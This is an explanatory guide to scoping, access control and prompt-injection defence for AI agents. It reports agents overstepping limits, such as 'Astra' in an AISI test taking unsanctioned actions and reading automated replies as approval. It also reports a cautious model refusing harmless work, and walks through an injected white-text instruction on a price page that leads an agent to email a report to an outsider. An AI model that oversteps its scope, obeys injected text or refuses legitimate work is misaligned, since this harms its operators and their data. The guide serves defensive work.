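ASD and its partners recommend giving an agent clear, constrained objectives and explicit "do-not-do" rules, and having it stop and escalate to a person by default when it is uncertain. The failures above suggest what to include in each part of an instruction.

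1. *The result wanted.* The user should describe something that a person can check, and avoid open-ended words such as "maximise". The instruction should also name the parts that the agent may leave out. AISI sees good reason to think that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, and permission to deliver an incomplete result gives the agent an acceptable way to finish.

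2. *The systems and data in scope.* The list should be closed, so that anything not on it is out of scope. The July prompt listed some permitted and some forbidden systems and left everything else open. Punto Informatico reports that Astra justified some of its actions on the grounds that they were not forbidden. Each entry also needs a purpose, because "internet access for downloading tools" permits much less than "internet access".

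3. *The forbidden actions.* Some actions are harmful even on a permitted system. They include changing other people's records, using credentials that the agent did not receive for the task, creating accounts, posing as a person, and testing a suspected flaw on a live system. Nobody can list every such action, so this list supports the closed list of systems and cannot replace it.

4. *The budget.* A limit on steps, time and money ends a long search for a way around an obstacle. In the Zero Energy test, the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A two-hour limit would have ended a typical run long before it succeeded. But a budget does little against a quick shortcut, and the gym agent needed only minutes.

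5. *What to do when blocked.* The agent should stop, report what blocked it, and wait for a named person to answer. Asking is not enough by itself. Astra often requested permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when its own reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated. The instruction should therefore state that silence, an automated message or a vague answer is not permission. The operator also has to make sure that somebody actually reads the questions.

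Before the agent starts, someone should check that it can finish the task within the scope and that the instructions describe its surroundings correctly. Professional testers have made both mistakes, including the error in AISI's July prompt. Anthropic reports four incidents in which Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. An agent that follows a false description can do harm without leaving the written scope. AISI now plans to check that each task is correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

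### The report agent's instruction, rewritten

The manager's original instruction was "Prepare the quarterly sales report and send it to the board." With the five parts filled in, it might read:

> *Result:* Write a report of at most ten pages on sales from July to September, with totals by region and product that match the ledger. Compare our prices with those of the three competitors on the attached list. If you cannot find their prices, leave the comparison out and say so in the report.
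>
> *Systems and data:* Read the sales summary, which contains no customer names, and the ledger for the same three months. Read the competitors' public price pages. You may give the chart subagent only the totals. Send one email with the report to the board's mailing list. Everything else is out of scope.
>
> *Forbidden:* Do not open customer records, change any data, use a password or account that you did not receive for this task, or contact anyone outside the mailing list. If you notice a security flaw, report it to me without testing it.
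>
> *Budget:* Use at most 100 steps, two hours and $20, including the subagent's work.
>
> *If blocked:* If a system refuses a request, or the task seems to need something outside this scope, stop and tell me what happened. Do not try another way in. Continue only after I have answered your question. An automatic reply or no reply means no.

The new instruction settles most of what the agent decided for itself in the earlier example. The agent no longer reads customer records or chooses its own search engine queries. Using the mailing list also avoids the problem with the former board member, as long as someone at the company keeps the list up to date. The limits restrict what the agent may do, but it still chooses the charts, the wording and the order of the work.

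Most of the limits apply to any reporting task, so the operator can write them once, with advice from the people who own the data, and the manager only has to fill in the desired result and the period for each report. This also prevents a manager in a hurry from authorising access he has no right to give.

A closed list will sometimes be too short. If refunds are in a table that nobody thought of, the agent will stop and ask, and the manager will have to extend the scope or do without the data. These questions are annoying, and a user who gets too many may start to approve them without reading. For the first few runs, a list that is too short is still better than one that is too long, because each question shows the operator something the scope left out. Once someone has decided that the agent should have the refunds table, the operator can add it to the standard instruction.

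### Why written limits need enforcement outside the model

A written scope, like the written rule against emailing customer data, makes a violation less likely but cannot rule it out. The agent may misread a limit, decide that an exception is harmless, or take an ambiguous reply as consent. Astra did the last two in AISI's simulation, even though its instructions included the limits.

Security practitioners make the same point about training a model to behave well. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Zack Korman of the security firm Embroidery compares relying on such training to guarding against disloyal staff by hiring only nice people. Paul Cragg, of the security company NormCyber, advises companies to put limits in the systems the agent connects to, so that it cannot delete production data, for example, however its instructions are worded.

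Most of the limits in the rewritten instruction have a counterpart in software:

| Limit in the instruction | Enforcement outside the model |
|---|---|
| Read only the sales summary and the ledger | A database account that can open nothing else |
| Change no data | Read-only access |
| Send one email to the board's list | A mail tool that accepts one message to that address |
| Read only three competitors' price pages | A network filter that allows only those sites |
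| Stay within 100 steps, two hours and $20 | Scaffolding that ends the task at any of these limits |
| Stop when blocked | Scaffolding that pauses the task after a refused request |

The last row is only a partial match. The scaffolding can detect that a database refused a query, but not that the agent has found the legitimate route too slow and is looking for another. Violations of "Report a security flaw without testing it" are even harder to detect, because a test may look like an ordinary request. For limits like these, the operator has to rely on the wording of the instruction and on restricting the damage the agent could do if it ignored it.

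Enforcement is also difficult when the agent acts on someone else's system. The gym's software should have stopped one member from cancelling another's booking, but Andrew could not add that check. He could have restricted the agent by giving it a tool that only makes and cancels his own bookings, instead of one that can send any request to the gym's website. ASD's notice advises individuals to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and to review their actions, particularly those that may affect other people. It also warns companies with online services that agents may find and exploit their flaws quickly and on a large scale.

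Technical limits can fail as well. AISI says that sandboxing, which isolates an agent in a confined environment, may become less reliable as models get better at escaping. Even the experts who built Zero Energy left an error in a router that let the agents reach internal services sooner than intended. An operator should keep the written limits even where software enforces them, because an agent that never attempts a forbidden action doesn't need the software to stop it.

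The written scope also lets reviewers judge the agent's work afterwards. AISI could count 19 unsanctioned actions because it had an intended boundary to compare them with, although the prompt omitted part of that boundary. With only the manager's original one-line request, a reviewer could not have told whether the agent broke a rule by reading the customer records.

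## Giving each subtask only the access it needs

The rewritten instruction limits the report agent to the sales summary, the ledger and three competitors' price pages. Enforcing that limit requires a database account that can read only the summary and the ledger. Few companies have such an account ready, because they create accounts for people and job roles. A finance analyst gets her role's permissions on her first day and keeps them until she changes jobs, though on most days she uses only a few. The company tolerates the extra access because she has little reason to look at the payroll and would have to explain herself if she did.

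The access an agent needs changes within minutes. The report agent needs the ledger while it checks totals, the web while it compares prices, and the mail tool once, at the end. If its account covers the whole task, it can send email while it is still reading web pages written by strangers. An account that covers every task the company might give it allows even more. The agent may use any of this access if a step seems to serve its goal, so access that the current subtask doesn't need is a risk for as long as the account is open.

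The operator can't list the agent's needs in advance either, because the agent chooses its steps as it works. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege under these conditions, and leave the question open. Part of the answer is to decide access later, one subtask at a time. For example, the operator may not know beforehand whether the agent will need to draw a chart, but once the agent reaches that subtask, the access it requires is clear.

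### The confused deputy

Hardy (1988), in *The Confused Deputy*, describes an accident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. So that the compiler could save statistics on its own use, Tymshare gave it permission to write to any file in the compiler's home directory, which also held the company's billing records. A customer learned the billing file's name and entered it as the destination for the debugging output. The customer had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

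According to Hardy, the compiler's code was correct until Tymshare added the permission. After that, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, and it could not specify which one it was using for a particular file. Checking for the billing file's name would have protected only that file, and the directory held others. Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs turned out to need more than two.

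Hardy's solution is the *capability*, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the debugging output. A customer without a capability for the billing file could not send the debugging output there, because a file's name would no longer be enough to open it.

The report agent has the same problem as the compiler if it uses the operator's account to read the finance database for a manager who isn't allowed to see it. Prompt injection also makes the agent easier to confuse than the compiler.

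### The procurement agent and the patching agent

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies illustrate the problem with a hypothetical organisation that uses an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. For convenience, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews these permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access. The attacker can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert, and the logs look normal because every action is recorded under a trusted agent's name.

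In the other case, an agent that installs security patches has write access to the whole file system. A malicious employee outside the IT group asks it to patch all devices and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, deleting logs that might have shown an intrusion.

These cases need different fixes. Checking who was asking would have done little for the purchasing organisation, since the attacker's requests came through the agent itself. Narrower access would have limited the loss, for example by letting the agent prepare payments but requiring another system to release them. Limiting the patching agent's write access to software folders would have protected the logs no matter who asked. Checking the employee's own rights would also have protected the logs.

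### Whose identity the agent uses

If three agents share one database account, the database cannot give them different permissions, and its log cannot show which agent read a record. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends giving each agent its own identity, with its own cryptographic keys, and keeping a register of agents and their approved roles. Systems should refuse any agent or key that is not on the register, and someone should regularly compare the register with the agents that are running.

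In filings to NIST, Okta, Cloudflare, Ericsson and others called for similar measures, including unique credentials for agents, limited authorisation and revocation at machine speed, according to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026). Some of these companies sell identity services and would profit from such requirements, but an operator probably cannot limit an agent that its systems cannot tell apart from others. Subagents that exist for only a few minutes are harder to register. For them, a temporary identity that names the parent agent is probably enough, as long as the parent has a permanent identity and a human owner.

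The operator then has to choose between giving the agent a person's credentials and giving it its own. An agent that logs in as the manager can open only what he can, which prevents the confused deputy problem in the sales report example. But it can also open his inbox, his staff's files and everything else he has access to, and the log records its actions as his. An agent with its own account is logged under its own name and can have much narrower access, though it may also have access that its user lacks, as the patching agent did.

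In a better arrangement, the agent presents a *token*, a digital pass that names both the agent and the person it is working for, and the database answers a query only if both are allowed to make it. Booth and colleagues include this link between agents and particular users among their aims, and propose to build on OAuth, a standard that gives one program limited access to another.

Requiring both the agent and the person making the request to have permission can be too strict. This rule would stop the patching agent from deleting logs for an ordinary employee, but it would also stop the agent from installing a patch for him, because he has no right to install patches himself. If the company wants staff to be able to request patches, it can offer a service that only installs approved patches. Like Tymshare's compiler, the service has more access than the person using it, but an employee cannot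 use that access for anything else.

### When to check access and when to end it

Some systems check an agent's permissions once, when it starts, and reuse the result. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a customer-support agent that gets broad access this way and uses another company's scheduling component, which nobody has reviewed properly. An attacker takes over the component. Because the agent still relies on the stored results, the attacker can reach customer account management functions and then the agents that handle billing and refunds. Checking permissions again at each tool call would have given the system a chance to refuse.

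Most companies do not check an agent's authorisation when it attempts an action. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 IT and security leaders in a study commissioned by the security vendor Cequence. According to IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, 34.2% said their organisations check at that point, 37.6% said they evaluate authorisation in periodic reviews, and 21.3% said they rely on standing permissions. Almost half (48.5%) were very confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% set up agents with least privilege.

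In the same survey, 65% reported that an agent had acted outside its intended scope, and 29.2% of those (about 19% of the whole sample) reported a measurable effect on the business. The study attributes this to standing permissions. That is plausible, but supporting it would require comparing companies that check every action with companies that don't. Even that comparison could mislead, because companies that check more also notice more out-of-scope actions. Cequence has a commercial interest in the conclusion. The sample also includes organisations that were still evaluating agents, so some answers may describe plans rather than actual use.

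Access should also expire automatically. The Australian Signals Directorate advises against letting agents change their own privileges, and against unapproved delegation without an expiry time and a record of who granted what. The report agent has a two-hour budget, so its token can expire after two hours, and fifteen minutes is probably enough for the chart subagent. An attacker who steals a token can use it until it expires, so operators also need a fast way to revoke tokens. Tasks that take all day need token renewals. If renewal is automatic, expiry no longer limits a running agent, so each renewal should repeat the original check and confirm that the task is still open.

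### Attenuation

When an agent delegates a subtask, the access it passes on should be no wider than its own. Security engineers call this rule *attenuation*. In the language of sets, the delegate's access must be a subset of the delegator's. Suppose the report agent has the access

R = {sales summary, totals, ledger, price pages, chart tool, email to the board}

and requests the following access for its chart subagent:

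Q = {totals, ledger, customer records, chart tool}

The software grants only what the two sets have in common, written Q ∩ R:

Q ∩ R = {totals, ledger, chart tool}

Whether a request for the customer records is a mistake or an attack, the report agent cannot disclose them because it never had access to them.

Q ∩ R still includes the ledger, although the charts need only the totals. Attenuation sets an upper limit on access, but least privilege usually requires granting less. The operator therefore also needs a list of what a charting subtask requires, N = {totals, chart tool}, and should grant only Q ∩ R ∩ N = {totals, chart tool}.

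Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, provide code that applies the rule separately to four sets: the data an agent may read, what it may infer about people, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. Their example is a chain of agents that handles citizens' complaints for an Indian public office. A document attached to a complaint contains an instruction to pay a refund of 5,000 rupees, and one agent asks for the next to be given the right to pay it. The first agent doesn't have that right, so the second gets only permission to update the file, through a token that expires after 900 seconds. The software withholds the right to pay without having to recognise the attack. It also records which rights it removed, which is a useful warning of possible attacks because a legitimate subtask should seldom need access that the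 delegating agent lacks.

Attenuation can prevent a confused deputy only if the chain of delegation starts from the access of the person making the request. Here, the report agent's access, R, must be a subset of the manager's access, M. Otherwise, the report agent can start with the operator's wide account, and the manager can receive figures he is not allowed to see even if every later delegation obeys the rule. Darapaneni and colleagues check each action against the rights of the agent that takes it and call this the structural answer to the confused deputy, but it works only if those rights were limited to the requester's at the start.

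Because the rule stops an agent from passing on a right it lacks, the agent at the top must hold every right that any of its subagents will need. The report agent, for example, must have access to the chart tool even if it never draws a chart. With many specialised subagents, the coordinating agent ends up with the widest access and becomes the best target for an attacker. The operator can avoid this by letting the agent pass on some rights that it cannot use itself, or by having a separate service issue the subagents' tokens within the limits of the manager's access.

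### Out-of-scope actions along a chain

Darapaneni and colleagues also calculate how much attenuation might help. In their model, each handoff has an 8% chance of requesting wider access than the delegator has. Without controls every such request succeeds, so the chance that the final action is out of scope after k handoffs is 1 − 0.92^k. Attenuation stops 95% of the excessive requests. A check on the final action stops 90% of what remains. Their formulas give these chances of an out-of-scope action:

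| Handoffs | No controls | Attenuation | Attenuation and a check on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 22.1% | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 8 | 48.7% | 3.2% | 0.32% |

The 8%, 95% and 90% are illustrative values, not measurements, and the table's results mostly follow from them. If attenuation stops 95% of excessive requests, it will cut the risk by a factor of 15 to 20. If the chance per handoff were 1% instead of 8%, the risk over eight handoffs without controls would be 7.7% instead of 48.7%. A simulation of 20,000 tasks for each chain length agreed with the formula, which confirms the arithmetic but isn't evidence about real agents.

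The model also assumes that the handoffs are independent and equally well controlled. But an attacker who controls the material at the start of the chain could corrupt several handoffs at once, and Darapaneni and colleagues expect handoffs between agents to have weaker controls than the one from a person to the first agent. Shortening the chain helps whatever the true rates are, because a handoff that the operator removes cannot go wrong. Attenuation also doesn't stop an agent from misreading the goal while staying within its access, which happens in 34% of the model's eight-handoff chains.

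### Counting the tools an agent does not use

In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) measure excess access by dividing the number of tools an agent used by the number available to it. An agent that has 15 tools and uses only the 4 it needs scores 4/15, or 0.27. If the operator removed the other 11, it would score 1.

They measured the ratio on OpenClaw, the agent software from the gym booking. By default, OpenClaw offers every tool in every session, including one that runs commands on the computer and one that starts subagents. An agent that summarised a document used 1 of 15 tools, a ratio of 0.067. The average over 500 generated tasks was 0.053.

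Their own software, AgentWarden, guesses the type of task from the user's first message, then lists only the tools for that type in the agent's instructions and blocks the rest. A summarising task, for example, gets four tools. In a comparison on 100 tasks, AgentWarden reduced the average number of available tools from 13.0 to 4.5 and raised the ratio from 0.078 to 0.227. Fixed lists for each type of task raised it to 0.177 on their own, about two-thirds of the improvement, and a policy learned from past sessions added the rest. The paper also compares a ratio of 0.557 with AgentWarden to the 0.053, but the 0.557 comes from 20 live sessions and the 0.053 from the 500 generated tasks, so the comparison on the same 100 tasks is a better measure of AgentWarden's effect.

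A high ratio is a poor target because an agent with only one tool scores 1 as soon as it uses that tool. The training rewarded a high ratio, and in later tests the learned policy offered only a memory search for every type of task, so AgentWarden had to go back to its fixed lists. The ratio also counts a tool that can run any command the same as one that reads a file, and it counts a database tool only once even if that tool opens every table. An operator can use the ratio to find tools that nobody needs, but should look at the dangerous ones first.

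Removing tools barely helped against malicious instructions hidden in the material the agent read. In the standard AgentDojo tests, these instructions succeeded in 90.3% of cases without AgentWarden and 88.9% with it. AgentWarden checks tool calls, but the attack is in the text that the tools return, and an attacker can often do harm with just the tools the task needs.

### NIST's work on agent identity

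NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE) published the paper by Booth and colleagues in February 2026 and accepted comments until 2 April. The paper proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would cover how systems distinguish agents from people, grant and delegate access, log agents' actions, and track the origin of the data agents use. Besides OAuth, the candidate standards include SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and SCIM, which creates and removes accounts across several systems. The project would produce a practice guide with examples that the centre builds from commercial technology.

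The proposed project covers agents inside a company and leaves agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It would help the employer in the sales example, but not the gym, whose booking system had to deal with a stranger's agent.

The paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the announcement of a November talk by one of the paper's authors. In a post drawing on these responses, NIST warns about current practices that are risky for agents and notes that many of the problems have existed in identity management for decades. Respondents to NIST's separate request for information on agent security see its existing digital identity guidelines as a necessary but incomplete foundation, according to the Technology Policy Institute.

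In mid-November, the page for NCCoE's project *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still listed its status as "Soliciting Comments". (SI stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of AI.) NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and was accepting more on a rolling basis. Operators deploying agents now will have to combine existing standards themselves, and will probably need to revise the result when a guide appears.

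### What narrow access costs

Access rules caused problems at Tymshare long before AI agents existed. Hardy recalls that each new restriction broke some legitimate program, and each new exception made some secure program insecure. The last time he wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

AgentWarden also blocked legitimate work. Of the 117 tool calls it stopped in the 500 generated tasks, about 22 were harmless attempts to write files. Sidik and Rokach attribute the errors to training examples that were almost all calls to block. On AgentDojo, the agent completed 89.7% of ordinary tasks, down from 90.7%. That is a difference of one task out of 97, too small to distinguish from chance. How much legitimate work a real company would lose depends on how well its lists match its work, because a task will fail every time if the list omits a tool it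 needs.

The way staff respond to a failure can matter more than the failure itself. A manager whose report fails the evening before a board meeting will ask for an account that works. Whoever grants it has good reason to give it broad access, so that the manager doesn't call again, and little reason to withdraw it the next day. The purchasing organisation in the agencies' scenario gave its agent broad access for much the same reason.

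Operators can reduce this pressure by making a small, temporary extension easier to get than a permanent one. When the database denies the report agent access, the request could go to the data's owner, who adds one table for this task only and sets it to expire with the rest of the agent's access. This works only if the owner answers within minutes. Where nobody can answer that quickly, starting with somewhat wider access to data that would do little harm if it leaked is better, as long as the strict limits stay on sending, paying, deleting and reading personal records.

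## Guarding the plan against instructions hidden in tool results

The report agent reads competitors' price pages, which people outside the company write. Narrow access limits the damage an instruction on one of those pages can do, but doesn't stop the agent from following it.

The model receives the user's request and the web page it retrieves as one text, so an instruction that a stranger wrote into the page can influence which subgoal the model chooses next. Developers put markers around tool results and train models to give those results less authority than the user's words. Both defenses can fail, because the markers are also text and models don't always behave as trained.

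Data and instructions are hard to separate, even in principle. If a web page gives a new address for the price list, the agent should go there. An agent that never changed its plan in response to what it read would be of little use on the web.

### From a price page to an unwanted email

Suppose the agent has the manager's original one-line request, so it chooses the recipients itself. One price page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for AI systems to send a copy of any report that uses these prices to an outside address. The instruction is worded as a routine condition of use.

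The web tool returns the page as plain text, so the white sentence looks like any other. The model reads it along with the prices and adds a subgoal to its plan. For several steps nothing seems wrong, as the agent checks the totals against the ledger and hands the charts to its subagent. Then it emails the report to the board and to the outside address, and tells the manager that the board has the report. The mail server accepts both messages because the account is allowed to send email.

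The attacker never accessed the company's systems directly and didn't need to know that the report existed. They only needed an agent with something worth stealing to read the page.

### Tools, memory and subagents

An agent reads the descriptions of its tools before it reads any web page, and anyone who writes a description can put an instruction in it. A misleading description can steer the agent even if it contains no instruction, because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions, according to the Australian Signals Directorate. Attackers also publish malicious tools under the same or similar names as legitimate ones. Some tools load new code while they run, so a tool that was harmless when the operator reviewed it may become harmful later. The directorate and other agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, regular checks of everything on it, and descriptions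 in a standard format without persuasive language.

An injected sentence can outlast the task if the agent saves it in its notes. The agent may read it weeks later as something it wrote itself, and by then removing the web page no longer helps. Messages from subagents cause similar confusion. If a subagent reads the price pages and includes the sentence in its summary, the report agent receives it from a trusted subagent instead of from a stranger's website. Operators should therefore record where each note and message came from, and treat anything derived from outside text as outside text.

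### The red-teaming competition

In late 2025, Gray Swan, a security company, held a public competition in *red-teaming*, which means attacking a system to test it. Its partners included the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (part of NIST) and several model developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

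Each participant saw an agent in the middle of a harmless task, such as checking email, and wrote the text for one place an outsider could control, such as the body of a marketing email. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and its final message to the user gave no sign of it. In one scenario, the harmful action was marking an urgent email about a contract as read.

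The attack success rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.8% for Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had proposed the competition, but participants did not see the models' names, so they could not favour one.

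Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. Participants could read the agent's conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, and the organisers had asked developers to switch off their filters. But the rates are too low in one respect, because they leave out harmful actions that the agent's final message revealed. With those included, Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, almost twice its official rate. A user who notices an attack can respond sooner, but the harmful action, such as sending an email, has already happened.

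Attackers can also reuse successful attacks against other models and in other scenarios. When Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on all the models, the 44 that had worked against Opus 4.5 had success rates of 44% to 81% against the other models. One participant's template, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models.

Gray Swan has since repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Newer models do better on its benchmark. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimates of an attacker's chance of success within 15 attempts: 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. But a good score against known attacks is weak evidence that a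 model will resist new ones. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models without outside defences against a stronger automated attacker, and the best model resisted in only 66% of scenarios.

### Filters and training

A filter looks for instructions in a tool's output and blocks or removes them before the model reads the output. The Australian Signals Directorate expects such input controls to reduce the risk only partially. Google says that combining filters with model training and other safeguards makes attacks more difficult and expensive, but doesn't claim that this stops every attack.

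Published figures show that safeguards reduce successful attacks but don't eliminate them. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's safeguards cut the success rate of single attacks on Opus 4.8 in coding from 7.03% to 2.09%. They helped less against a persistent attacker. An earlier VentureBeat article reported that when the older Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface, 200 attempts produced a breach 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Filters can also block harmless pages, so an operator should measure how much legitimate work they stop.

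*Spotlighting* requires fewer resources and marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. In tests reported in *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), it lowered the attack success rate from 11.1% to 8.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 23.2% to 22.1% for DeepSeek V3.1, and made no real difference for Kimi K2.5. There is little reason to leave it out, since it didn't reduce the number of harmless tasks these models completed, but its effect on attacks is too small to rely on.

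Training models to ignore injected instructions probably explains much of the difference in robustness between them. In the competition, robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its general ability. An operator benefits from choosing a resistant model, but the newest or most capable one may not be the most resistant. In the benchmark *INFUSE* (2026), attacks compromised 26.3% of runs with GPT-5 and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano.

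A cautious model may also refuse legitimate work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues report in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in one test. They suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks, so the rate in ordinary use may be much lower.

### Separating the planner from the reader

With filters and training, the model that reads the untrusted text still chooses the next step. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, divides these jobs between two models. For the sales report, it would work as follows:

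1. A *planning model* reads the manager's request and the tool descriptions, but no tool results. It writes a short program that reads the sales summary and the ledger, fetches the three price pages, extracts the prices, has the charts drawn and sends one email to the board's list.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. Where a step requires understanding a web page, the software passes the page to a *reading model*, which has no tools and returns only what the program asked for, such as a price.
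3. The software keeps track of where each value came from and checks the operator's rules before every tool call. A rule could, for example, block an email with ledger figures to anyone who may not see the ledger.

The injected sentence reaches only the reading model. Even if that model follows it, the model cannot send email, and the program has no step that emails the attacker. CaMeL thus guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the plan, as long as the planning model never receives that text.

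The text can still affect the steps already in the plan. The reading model may return a false price, which then goes to the board. If the program takes an email address from an untrusted document, an attacker can change the address. The rules in step 3 are meant for such cases, as *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains, but the operator has to write them. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises these rules as "temporally local", which suggests that a limit on a whole day's purchases, for instance, would need extra software.

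CaMeL also makes agents less capable, because the planning model has to write its program before it knows what the tools will return. Even when Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the model a full description of every tool's output format and set no rules for step 3, the share of 112 industrial tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Adding rules can reduce completion further. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on 16 banking tasks, and it completed 37.5% of them with its rules on, about half as many as with them off. One member of the first team helped design CaMeL and the second paper presents a rival system, so neither test is independent, and operators should measure the loss on their own tasks.

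In effect, CaMeL has a model write a new script for each request before anything untrusted can influence the script. This suits the quarterly report, whose steps are predictable, much better than a repair job in which each fix reveals the next problem.

The guarantee can also fail when agents delegate to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues hid an instruction in a database of job applicants, then asked three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to summarize the applicants and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The coordinating agent included the summary, with the hidden instruction, in its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user, and added an email to an outside address.

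One solution is to send instructions and data between agents separately, so that the receiving agent's planning model never sees the data. In tests with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. On the industrial tasks, the separation lowered task completion by another 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were probably not very strong. A better reason to trust the design than these results is that it doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack.

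### Refusing to combine three capabilities

A simpler rule for preventing leaks is to never combine three things in the same session: access to private data, text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. Security specialists often call this combination the "lethal trifecta". A session here means one run of the agent and everything the model reads during it. If one of the three is missing, an attacker cannot use an injected instruction to steal private data, whatever the model does.

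The report agent has all three, even with the rewritten instruction. The sales summary and the ledger are private, and the price pages come from outsiders. Restricting email to the board's list blocks one way to send data out, but the agent could also send data through the web tool, because the address of a page it requests can contain data. The network filter limits these requests to the three competitors' sites, but a competitor may want the figures.

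| Capability removed | What the company gives up | What an injected sentence could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | The report itself, which needs the sales figures | Distort the prices |
| Text from outsiders | The price comparison, unless a person enters the prices | Nothing, unless outsiders wrote some of the company's own records |
| Ways to send data out | Live web access and delivery by the agent | Distort the report that the manager then sends |

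Splitting the work into two sessions is probably best here. The first session reads the price pages and has no access to company data. It fills in a table with fixed rows and columns, and ordinary software discards any entry that is not a plausible price. The second session receives the table, reads the sales figures and emails the board, but has no web tool. Only numbers pass between the sessions, so the injected sentence cannot reach the second session. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends separate roles for agents, such as "Reader" and "Actuator".

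The company has to accept that the agent can't search the web once it has opened the ledger. If sales in one region have fallen sharply, the agent can't look for news that might explain the drop, and can only note the question in the report. If the board wants a summary of competitors' announcements, the first session has to pass on free text, which could contain a hidden instruction. The company would then have to restrict the email instead, by having the agent save a draft for a person to check and send.

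Even under the rule, an agent with no way to send data out can still delete records or falsify a report if its permissions allow it. Applying the rule strictly would also make some agents useless, such as an email assistant that reads a private inbox containing messages from strangers and sends replies. Such an agent needs limits on whom it may write to, approval before it sends, or a design such as CaMeL.

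### What to ask a vendor to prove

An operator buying an agent should ask the vendor how often attacks succeed in the setting where the agent will be used. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into a chat, but on an average of 3.77% of those hidden in tool results and other outside content. Only the second figure applies to the price pages. Rates also differ between agent settings. VentureBeat reports a rate of about 31% for Opus 4.8 in a browser, before safeguards, compared with 7.03% in coding, though the two tests used different attackers.

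The vendor should also give the success rate for repeated attempts. Against Opus 4.6 on a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be close to 100%. It is presumably lower because some scenarios resist nearly every attack. The operator can't calculate one rate from the other, so it should ask for the rate at the number of attempts it expects to face. For example, a stranger can email an assistant every day, but a competitor gets only four chances a year if the agent reads its page once a quarter.

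An attack success rate of zero needs the same scrutiny. Attacks on Opus 5 in a browser failed in all 129 of Anthropic's test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true rate could be as high as about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level. The operator should ask who ran the test, whether the attackers could adapt to the defences, and which version and settings they attacked. It should also ask how many harmless tasks the agent completed with the same defences on.

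In the most useful demonstration, the vendor assumes that an attacker has already fooled the model, and replaces the model's next output with a forbidden tool call, such as an email to an address that is not on the board's list. If the software outside the model refuses the call, that limit holds however clever the injected text is. The operator can repeat the test for each limit, and again after every update.

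## Deciding which steps need human approval

A person has to decide some steps because software can block an email to an address that is not on the board's list, but it can't judge whether the report attached to a permitted email is fit to send.

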